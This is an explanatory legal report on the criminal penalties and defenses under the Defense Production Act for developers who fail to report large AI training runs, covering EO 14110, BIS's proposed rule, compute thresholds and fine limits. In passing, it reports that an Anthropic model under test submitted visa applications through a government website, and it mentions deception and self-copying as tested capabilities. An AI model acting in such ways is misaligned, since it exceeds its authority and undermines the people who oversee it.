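# Defense Production Act penalties for failing to report AI training runs

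## The AI reporting order and the law behind it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad directive on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training to the federal government. Congress had passed no law requiring this, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President direct and study private industry for national defense. Willfully refusing to supply information under the Act is a crime with a stated maximum fine of $10,000. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the permanent version of the reporting rule. The Act's penalties still matter because a later president could try to require reporting again without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the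 Act in force.

### Training runs and computing operations

Training is the process by which an AI model acquires its abilities. A developer passes data through a very large mathematical function, measures how far the output falls from the target, adjusts the function's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one such process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that surveys US industry, defined "training run" in its proposed rule *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The definition covers any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including the fine-tuning that follows the main run.

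The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

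Governments count operations mainly because a company can estimate the total before the model exists. Nobody can test the abilities of a planned model, but the company knows roughly how many chips it will use, how fast they run and for how long, and can calculate the total from those figures. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes small firms. BIS pointed out in the Federal Register notice that exceeding the threshold takes vast computing power that small entities do not typically have.

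The number of operations is still a rough measure of a model's capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed number becomes a worse guide over time. A specialized model may also be dangerous at a fraction of the size of a general one.

### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out the reporting duty and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to put it into effect. The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", and to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it.

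The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that learns from broad data, generally without human labeling of each example, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that stop users from reaching those abilities.

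A company could argue for a long time about whether an unfinished model met that description. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, to apply until the Secretary wrote better ones:

- for a model, training that used more than 10^26 operations;
- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure;
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with the machines in a single data center and network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

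A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so an actual run would take longer.

Model developers had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. The first was any training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around it. The second was who owned and held the model's weights (anyone who copies the weights has the model) and how the company guarded them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company had done in response. Until the government issued its own testing standards, the results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software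 flaws, on using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and on the model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster.

Section 4.2 named no penalty for any of this. Whatever force the duty had came from the statute underneath it. (A separate part of the section concerned cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models. It drew on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and has its own enforcement rules.)

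### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and must renew most of its powers periodically. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three original titles that survive. Title I lets the President require businesses to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides for loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production of what the country needs for its defense. Title VII contains the general provisions, including the definitions, the expiry clause and the power to collect information.

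Title I is the better known power, and the government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to give vaccine-related contracts priority over other orders. It would have been a poor fit for AI reporting because in 2023 the government wanted to find out who was building a model rather than buy one. Title I's conditions would also have been awkward to meet. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

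The order cited the DPA as a whole. In its Federal Register notice, BIS cited the specific provision, section 705 in Title VII. That section lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It expressly covers information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS, and BIS had long used it to survey defense suppliers.

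Training-run reporting therefore had to qualify, in effect, as a study of the defense industrial base, and BIS took care to present it as one. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so the government needs to know how many American companies can build the most advanced ones, in case it has to stimulate the development of such models. BIS said the government also needs test results, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details, because an adversary could disable or manipulate a model that the military depends on. It also wanted information about dangerous capabilities so that the defense industry can prepare for enemies who use them.

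The first of these arguments describes an ordinary industrial survey, but the last goes beyond one, and BIS officials were open about the wider aim. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), one official called the proposal an extension of the agency's long history of industrial surveys, while another described it as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". Critics of the Act object in general to stretching it this way. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that a law made to mobilize industry for war has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention, under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. A company resisting a reporting demand would probably start with that argument.

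### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

BIS first gathered the information through a one-time mandatory survey in January 2024. On September 11, 2024, it proposed a standing rule (89 FR 73612) that would have worked in stages.

A company would email BIS each April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond and could ask for more time. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

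The proposal changed several of the order's terms. It replaced the vague "intent to develop" with a plan for the next six months. It applied the threshold to "any AI model training run", so that a company could not avoid the first notice by arguing that its model was too harmless to count as dual-use. For clusters, it raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. It left biological models to a separate survey. It also added a fourth topic for questions that is not in the order. This open-ended topic covers other information about a model's safety and reliability, and any activities or risks of concern to national security.

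BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and expected the number to grow. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computation than the model threshold. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Even if the estimate was several times too low, the paperwork would have been a trivial expense for a company able to afford such a large training run. If a company had a reason not to report, it was more likely to be secrecy than cost. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat submissions as confidential under section 705.

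The system depended on companies to report themselves. BIS would send its questions only after a company's first email, and the proposed text had no procedure for finding a company that never sent one, although section 705 does permit inspections. The text also set no penalty of its own. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot punish anyone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number it already held for its industrial surveys.

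### Revocation, and the position in late 2026

BIS never issued a final rule. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

No federal duty to report training runs appears to exist in late 2026. Trump's June 2 order on advanced models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by testing their hacking abilities, and the amount of computation used to train them is not a stated criterion. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access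 to Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the scheme relies on incentives to participate and has no statutory enforcement authority. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Six companies signed further voluntary commitments at the White House on September 29, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

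The nearest thing to a mandate came in October. After the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website, a White House task force announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, observed that the task force did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The demand also covers incidents that have already happened, whereas the 2023 order was meant to inform the government about a model before it was finished. A duty closer to the 2023 one was still only proposed on October 26, when DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on an advocacy group's plan to make companies disclose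 how they use AI to develop new models.

### The legal tools

Refusing to report under section 705 is a misdemeanor, a crime less serious than a felony. Federal misdemeanors carry at most a year in jail, and prosecutors must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt. Section 705 does not provide for civil penalties, which many regulators rely on for routine enforcement. A civil penalty is a fine without a criminal conviction, and the government usually has to show only that a violation more likely than not took place.

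The government also has ways to get the information. Section 705 allows it to issue a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. Section 706 allows it to ask a judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, to make a company comply with the Act. Disobeying a court order is contempt, and a judge can punish it or impose a fine that grows until the company obeys.

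Suppose a developer had begun a training run of more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and sent nothing when BIS asked about it. What could the government have done?

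## The maximum punishment for failing to report

The government could have prosecuted the company under section 705(c), which has a stated maximum fine of $10,000. However, a separate sentencing law appears to raise the maximum for a company to $200,000 per offense, and would allow more if prosecutors could prove that the failure to report had made someone money or cost someone else money.

### The wording of section 705(c)

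The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* punishes any person who "willfully fails to perform any act required" by that section, or by a rule, regulation or order under it.

The regulations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* define a person as an individual, corporation, partnership or any other organized group, whether or not it is for profit. "Any person" would therefore include a company, university or nonprofit laboratory that trained a large enough model. "Willfully" means, roughly, that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, so an honest mistake about the size of a training run would not be a crime.

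The "act required" can come from a regulation, so BIS can create duties that carry criminal penalties without a new law from Congress. Its existing rules require anyone who receives a survey to send a complete and adequate response by the deadline in the covering letter. BIS treats a response as noncompliant if it gives only totals where the survey asked for specifics. Asking for more time does not suspend the deadline, and a private nondisclosure agreement does not excuse noncompliance. A developer that deliberately left its largest training run out of its response could therefore commit the same offense as one that did not respond at all.

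The quarterly deadlines that BIS proposed in September 2024 never became binding. They would have formed a new section 702.7 of the regulations, but that part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of current regulations, ends at section 702.6. Executive Order 14110 could not substitute for them, because it instructed the Secretary of Commerce to impose a duty on companies rather than imposing one itself. The clearest case for prosecution would have been a refusal to answer the mandatory survey of January 2024. A company that refused might still have been prosecuted after the order was revoked, because section 706 preserves prosecutions for earlier offenses when a power or rule under the Act ends.

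On conviction, a judge can impose a fine, a prison term of up to one year, or both. Section 103 in Title I of the U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) sets the same penalty for people who refuse priority orders or hoard scarce materials. Section 705(d) also applies it to anyone who willfully leaks confidential submissions. An official who disclosed how a developer guards its model weights would face the same stated maximum as a developer that refused to describe those safeguards to the government.

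The stated maximum fine for failing to report was $1,000 from 1950 until Congress raised it to $10,000 in 1992. The U.S. Code's amendment notes list no matching increase for leaks, so before 1992 an official who leaked a company's answers apparently already faced a fine of up to $10,000, ten times the maximum for a company that refused to answer.

The $1,000 maximum fine set in 1950 would be roughly $14,000 in 2026 dollars, and the $10,000 maximum set in 1992 would be roughly $23,000. The 1992 increase more than made up for four decades of inflation, but prices have more than doubled since, so $10,000 now buys less than $1,000 did in 1950.

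### Why the limit is probably $200,000

The general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, sets maximum fines for federal crimes. Under the U.S. Code's *Sentence of fine* (2011), the maximum is the largest of up to three figures: the fine in the law that creates the offense, a default fine for offenses of that seriousness, and twice the money gained or lost through the offense.

The default maximum fine depends on the longest prison term the offense carries. *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* (Berris and Bush, 2025), a Congressional Research Service chart, lists an offense with a maximum of one year as a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious kind. If the offense doesn't cause a death, the default maximum is $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization. Both are well above the $10,000 in section 705.

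Under section 3571(e), a lower fine applies only if the law that creates the offense exempts it from the general fines "by specific reference". Section 705 mentions neither section 3571 nor the federal criminal code. On an ordinary reading, the exemption does not apply, and the effective maximum for a company is $200,000.

Willfully failing to file a tax return is a close parallel, since it is also a misdemeanor that consists of withholding required information from the government. The tax code sets a maximum fine of $25,000 for an individual and $100,000 for a corporation. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024) tells prosecutors that the real limits are $100,000 and $200,000, because nothing in the tax code exempts the offense from section 3571. The manual cites *United States v. Looney*, a 2005 decision in which a federal appeals court gave the same reason.

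The stronger of a company's two arguments for the lower figure concerns timing. The general fines took effect in November 1987, so by 1992 a company that violated section 705 already faced a possible $200,000 fine. The company would argue that Congress had no reason to raise the stated figure from $1,000 to $10,000 unless it meant $10,000 to be the limit. A court would have to take this argument seriously, because one Congress cannot dictate the words that a later one must use. But the 1992 amendment changed a number and added no exemption, even though section 3571 already specified how to write one. Legislators who update an old statute may also overlook a general law that has made its figure obsolete.

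The company could also point out that officials themselves quote a maximum of $10,000. A Bureau of Industry and Security survey form, the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, warns recipients of "a maximum fine of $10,000". The Department of Justice gave the same figure for the matching Title I offense when it announced an investigation into the hoarding of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. These statements would be awkward for a prosecutor seeking $200,000, and a judge might consider them when choosing a fine. But they do not change the law, because an agency cannot lower a maximum that Congress has set.

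For an individual, the effective maximum is already the $100,000 that a recent bill would write into the Act.

### Fines based on gain or loss

Section 3571(d) allows a fine of up to twice the gross gain from an offense or twice the gross loss to other people, with no fixed dollar limit. Courts have used it to fine the electronics company LG Display $400 million for a single antitrust count and the engineering company Siemens $448.5 million for two violations of the foreign bribery law, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012).

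The gain from a failure to report is much harder to calculate. It has to come from the offense, which is failing to report rather than training the model. BIS's proposed rule did not require permission to train, so a company that reported on time could have built the same model and earned the same revenue from it. A report also would not have alerted investors or competitors, since BIS promised to keep submissions confidential.

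The most obvious gain from not reporting is the money saved on paperwork. The Federal Register notice's estimate works out to about 333 hours a year for each company. If a lawyer's or engineer's time costs $150 an hour, a company that filed nothing would save about $50,000 a year. Twice that is $100,000, which is less than the $200,000 fine available without any proof of gain.

Prosecutors might point to other people's losses to reach a larger sum. Suppose a company concealed poor security, thieves copied its model weights, and criminals used the model to attack a hospital. The hospital's losses could be large, but prosecutors would have to show that the failure to report caused them. Because the proposed rule gave BIS no power to order better security, prosecutors would need to explain what the government would have done with the report and why that would have prevented the attack.

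Under section 3571(d), a judge also cannot impose this kind of fine if doing so would "unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing process". A dispute about what officials would have done with a report they never received could easily have that effect.

The other rule, from *Southern Union*, is that a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum fine. A jury had convicted a natural gas distributor of storing mercury without a permit, an offense with a maximum fine of $50,000 per day. The trial judge concluded that the violation had lasted 762 days, which made the maximum $38.1 million, and imposed a $6 million fine and a $12 million community service obligation. The company objected that the jury had never decided how long the violation lasted. The Supreme Court agreed, relying on the Constitution's guarantee of a jury trial, and named gain and loss as examples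 of facts the jury must find.

The Department of Justice therefore advises prosecutors who want a fine based on gain or loss to put the necessary facts in the indictment and ask the jury for a specific finding on them. Otherwise, the defendant must admit those facts. The $200,000 default requires only a conviction.

### An example: four missed reports

If BIS had finished its rule and a company with a reportable training run had then ignored all four quarterly notification dates, from April to the following January, the maximum punishment would have depended on whether prosecutors could charge one offense or four.

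| Maximum | One count | Four counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated maximum fine, company or individual | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Effective maximum fine, individual | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Effective maximum fine, company | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Prison, individual | 1 year | 4 years, if the terms run one after another |

Section 705 is better read as supporting four counts, because it punishes the failure to perform "any act required", and under the proposed rule each notification was a separate act with its own date. The company could argue that it made a single decision not to take part and so committed only one offense. Courts tend to favor the defendant when a statute leaves real doubt about the number of offenses, but a rule with four dates leaves little doubt. A company that ignored a one-time survey would probably face one count, because it would have missed only one deadline.

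The number of violations does not rise with each day of delay. If section 705 had a daily fine like the one in *Southern Union*, the company could have been fined more than $13 million for the first missed notice alone over the nine months between the April deadline and the last one in January.

The number of counts could also depend on how the company refused. After a company sent a notice, BIS would ask follow-up questions and send back any incomplete answers, setting a new deadline each time. Each deadline would create another required act, so a company that sent its notices but withheld the details could commit more offenses than one that never wrote to BIS.

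All of these figures are upper limits. Before setting a fine, a judge must consider factors including the defendant's resources, the losses to others and the need to take away any illegal gain. A very large company could hardly claim that it couldn't afford the maximum, but if its failure to report had caused no measurable loss, its lawyers would have a good argument for a much lower fine.

### Who could go to prison

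A company cannot be imprisoned, so its punishment is the fine. To put anyone in prison, prosecutors would have to charge individual employees or directors and prove that each acted willfully.

Section 705 has no clause that makes officers responsible for a company's failure to report, so prosecutors would probably rely on the general federal rule that anyone who helps commit a crime, or causes someone else to commit it, is as guilty as the person who carries it out. The most likely defendant would be whoever decided not to answer, such as a chief executive who ordered staff to ignore BIS or a general counsel who knew the demand was binding and ignored it. An engineer who ran the training without knowing about the reporting duty would face little legal risk, and a chief executive would not be guilty merely for holding that position.

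The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey form requires an "authorizing official", meaning an executive or someone else with authority to answer for the organization, to give a name and title and certify that the answers are complete and correct. This helps identify who is responsible for a response, but if the company never returns the form, investigators would have to work out from emails and interviews who decided not to.

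The proposed AI rule also applied to individuals. A person who owned a computing cluster above the threshold would have had to report it, and prosecutors could have charged that person for failing to do so.

### Why a false report can cost more than silence

A company that lied in its answers to BIS would face a more serious charge under 18 U.S.C. 1001, *Statements or entries generally*. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, or to hide a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". A statement or fact is material, roughly, if it could influence an official decision. The maximum prison term is five years.

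That term makes the offense a felony. The false-statements law refers to the general fines instead of setting its own, so the maximum is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss. The fine is two and a half times the effective maximum for failing to report, and the possible prison term is five times as long. Four false quarterly reports could expose a company to $2 million in fines, compared with $800,000 for four missing reports.

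Under the proposed rule, a company that had reported once would have had to keep confirming that it had nothing new to disclose. To hide another training run above the threshold, it would have had to either send a false confirmation, which would be a felony, or send nothing, which would be a misdemeanor. Silence would have been legally safer, but it might have attracted attention because BIS would have been expecting an email.

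An official who omits a training run from a survey and then certifies the answers as complete has also made a false statement. The form warns signatories about section 1001 just above the signature, and the signed certificate identifies a person whom prosecutors could charge.

The false-statements law is harder to apply to a company that stays silent and submits no certificate, because its concealment provision requires a trick or scheme. Ignoring a letter probably would not qualify. A company might violate the provision if it disguised one large training run as several small ones or altered the records of how many chips the run used.

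### No civil penalty

Section 705 contains no civil penalty. BIS's regulations have a paragraph headed "Civil" under the consequences of failing to comply, but it provides only for a subpoena and a court order.

BIS also cannot take a company to court on its own, because the Act puts all litigation under the Attorney General's control. If a report was three weeks late, BIS could send a reminder, grant more time or issue a subpoena. It could also ask the Justice Department to prosecute or seek a court order, but it could not fine the company for the delay.

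## What prosecutors would have to prove, and a company's defenses

A company that ignored a BIS reporting demand would face no punishment until the Justice Department charged it and won a conviction. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a valid duty to report existed, that it applied to the company, that the company failed to report, and that the failure was willful. The failure to report would be easy to prove. The company would contest the other three points, and its defense would be stronger if it had told BIS why it was refusing than if it had stayed silent.

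### From a missed deadline to a criminal charge

BIS would first have to notice the missing report. If a company had never filed one, BIS might learn of the violation only through press coverage, a former employee or the company's own announcement of a very large model.

BIS would probably write to the company again, and it might issue a subpoena before involving prosecutors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of failure to comply* lists criminal punishment separately and does not require a subpoena first. A subpoena would still help prosecutors, because a company that had ignored one could hardly claim it didn't know it had to report.

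The Attorney General, not BIS, would decide whether to prosecute. Under the Justice Department's general charging policy, prosecutors should consider whether a noncriminal remedy would be adequate, and a court order to report often would be. The President can also dismiss the Attorney General, and an administration that had dropped the reporting policy would have little reason to prosecute a company for having defied it.

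A later administration might not have time to act. Most federal crimes, including this one, must be charged within five years. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a man who failed to register for the draft committed his offense when the registration period ended, and did not continue committing it each day afterward. By the same reasoning, the five years for a missed report would start at the deadline. For a company that refused to answer the January 2024 survey, the limit would expire in early 2029, around when the next president takes office.

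The department would not need a grand jury to bring the case, because prosecutors can charge a misdemeanor themselves. Section 706 of the Act allows the case to be brought in any district where an "act, failure to act, or transaction" making up the violation occurred. That would probably include the company's home district, and perhaps Washington, where BIS should have received the report.

### Proving that a training run was large enough

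Suppose a company trained a model for 100 days on 30,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so the total number of operations depends on how much of their theoretical speed they achieved. At 40%, the run used about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 reporting threshold, but at 38% it used about 0.985 × 10^26 and the company did not have to report it. To prove the run crossed the threshold, prosecutors would need the company's logs and an expert to explain them to a jury.

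Close cases might be common. *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, predicted that the thresholds would encourage some companies to build models and clusters just below them. The proposed BIS rule would have made the reporting duty harder to avoid because it also covered planned runs. An internal plan for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have triggered the duty even if the finished run fell below the threshold.

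The cluster threshold was also ambiguous. Morrison Foerster calculated that about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, using Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second per chip. That figure assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, the speed is about half as high, and it takes about 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. A company with 70,000 chips could argue in good faith that it had nothing to report, unless BIS had told it which figure to use.

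### What "willfully" means

The usual rule on willfulness comes from *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Bryan used other people to buy pistols, which he resold without a federal dealer's license. The evidence showed that he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that a defendant acts willfully if he knows his conduct is unlawful, even if he doesn't know which law it violates.

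The Court has required prosecutors to prove more when the law is technical. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 learned that banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. He went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks, each for less than that. The Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting up the transactions was itself a crime. Congress removed the willfulness requirement from that offense later that year.

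*Cheek v. United States* (1991) concerned an airline pilot who stopped filing tax returns after attending meetings of a group that opposed the tax system. The Court defined willfulness in tax cases as the intentional violation of a known legal duty. If the pilot sincerely believed that wages were not income, he had not acted willfully, even if that belief was unreasonable. His belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional was no defense, because it showed that he knew what the law required and had decided it was invalid.

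A company would argue that courts should treat training-run reporting like taxes and cash transactions rather than like street sales of guns. That argument would be hard to dispute, because nobody could guess from ordinary morality that using more than 10^26 operations to train a model creates a duty to report to the Commerce Department.

The choice of rule would matter little once BIS had sent a letter citing section 705, because the recipient would then know of the specific duty. It would matter most for a young company that crossed the threshold for the first time and had never heard from BIS.

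Prosecutors could also argue for a lower standard by pointing to the law on congressional subpoenas. Ignoring one is a crime if done "willfully", and in *Licavoli v. United States* (1961) the federal appeals court in Washington held that this requires only a deliberate failure to appear, even if a lawyer advised it. The comparison fits a company that defied a BIS subpoena better than one that missed a regulatory deadline, but a court would probably start from *Bryan* in either case.

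### Proving what a company knew

A company is generally responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors would therefore look for an employee who knew about the duty to report and chose not to comply. BIS's letters, the company's earlier reports and any comments it filed on the proposed rule would show that someone there knew about the duty.

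At a large AI developer, however, the engineers might know the size of the training run while only the lawyers know the reporting rule. Knowledge was similarly divided in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank filed no reports. A federal appeals court upheld convictions on 31 counts. It held that the jury could add together what different employees knew, and it cited the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties as evidence of willfulness.

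Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining what several innocent employees knew. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if one executive had seen both the BIS letter and the training plan. Ignorance would not protect an executive who suspected that a run was reportable and deliberately avoided finding out, since courts commonly treat such willful blindness as knowledge.

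### When a lawyer's opinion would help

A company can defend itself by showing that it relied on legal advice, but only if it sought the advice before acting, gave the lawyer all the important facts and followed the advice in good faith. It would also have to let prosecutors see its communications with its lawyers on the subject, and an email asking a lawyer to justify a decision the company had already made could ruin the defense.

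An honest but mistaken opinion that a run fell below the threshold would probably defeat the charge, because the company would have misunderstood a fact or the scope of a technical rule, which is not willful under *Cheek*. The defense would fail if the company had given its lawyer a lower operations count than the one its engineers were using.

Relying on a legal opinion that the reporting order was invalid would be much riskier. If the opinion rested on the Constitution, *Cheek* would probably defeat the defense. It is harder to say how a court would treat an opinion that the DPA did not authorize the demand. Prosecutors would argue that here, too, the company had studied a rule it knew about and decided to disobey it. The company would answer that section 705 punishes only failures to do what the section, or a rule made under it, requires, and that it sincerely believed it had no such duty.

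*United States v. Murdock* (1933) gives the company some support. A taxpayer refused to tell federal agents who had received certain payments because he wrongly believed the Constitution protected him from having to answer. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider his good faith. But *Cheek* is more recent, and there the Court stressed that the pilot could have taken his objections to court without breaking the law. An AI company could do the same by suing BIS before the deadline. A lawsuit and a letter explaining the refusal would make a far better record than a legal memo the company kept to itself.

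If the company's lawyers were right that the demand was invalid, the company's state of mind would not matter, because the company would have had no duty to comply.

### Whether AI reporting fits the Act

Morrison Foerster explained that an executive order can bind a private company only if the Constitution or Congress gives the President that power. The firm left open whether the DPA did so here.

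The government's best argument is the wording of section 705. The President may require whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and Congress expressly added industry studies to the section in 2003. The Act's definition of national defense covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. Section 705 does not limit a study to one survey or to companies that already sell to the military. It also explicitly authorizes the President to require reports, so the government would not have to infer that power from vague language.

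Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, makes the case against. Presidents have mainly used the Act to secure physical goods in a crisis, and AI was not in short supply. The 2023 order spoke of discrimination, fraud and the labeling of AI-generated content, which have little to do with defense. On this view its reporting rules were really preparation for future regulation. Mehra would require a concrete connection, or "nexus", between the reports and defense needs, a test drawn from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision on a different statute. (The court in that case struck down the President's order because it conflicted with federal labor law.)

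Much of this criticism concerns the order's general aims, but in a prosecution the court would look mainly at the BIS survey or rule that the company had disobeyed. BIS's Federal Register notice gave military reasons for collecting each kind of information. The history of ordering physical goods is also less relevant to section 705, which concerns information. Mehra accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries.

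The criticism is stronger against some of BIS's questions than others. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America. Questions about the number and size of AI training runs resemble that survey because they measure what an industry can produce. Quarterly questions about whether a model can deceive people or copy itself look more like safety supervision. BIS's open-ended category for other safety and national security matters would be the hardest to defend. A company that reported its training runs but withheld its test results would therefore have a better defense than one that refused to report anything.

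Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. The economic part of this argument is weak because BIS estimated that the paperwork would cost these companies very little. The political part is stronger because AI regulation attracts so much attention. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills, is of limited help to a company because Truman had no statute to rely on, while BIS would have section 705.

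### Less deference to the government's reading

Until 2024, judges often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), about ten weeks before BIS proposed its AI rule. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

This would hurt BIS more in a civil lawsuit over the rule than in a prosecution. The Supreme Court had already said in *United States v. Apel* (2014) that it had never held that the government's reading of a criminal law deserves deference. *Loper Bright* also recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Section 705 contains both that word and "in his discretion". A judge would decide where the President's discretion ends, but would have to respect choices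 within it. H.R. 7688, a pending bill in Congress, would delete both phrases and leave only "necessary", which would make the company's argument much stronger.

### Purpose and existing data

An AI company could base a defense on a precondition in section 705. The President must issue regulations ensuring that the government collects information only after a competent authority has defined the "scope and purpose" of the inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The eCFR heading of BIS's regulation on this, section 702.2, refers to "avoiding duplicative requests for information".

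The defense would ask for proof that BIS had done both before it sent its demand. BIS could probably supply that proof for computing totals and cluster locations. The open-ended category would again be a problem, because it is hard to define the scope of questions nobody has thought of yet.

A company could more plausibly claim duplication for test results. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, test their models. They could have argued that the department already had what it needed. But the institute's access was voluntary and covered only those two companies, so its data could not have adequately replaced an industry-wide study. A new reporting rule would face the same objection over models that developers now show the government under the voluntary scheme of June 2026. BIS could reply that a voluntary scheme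 does not give it a full count of large training runs.

The defense might fail even if the company proved a gap in BIS's paperwork. The precondition specifies what regulations the President must write, and a court might decide that a minor lapse in following those regulations did not cancel the company's duty to answer.

### Free speech and self-incrimination

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to challenge reporting laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court objected that the law forced companies to give opinions on contested political subjects.

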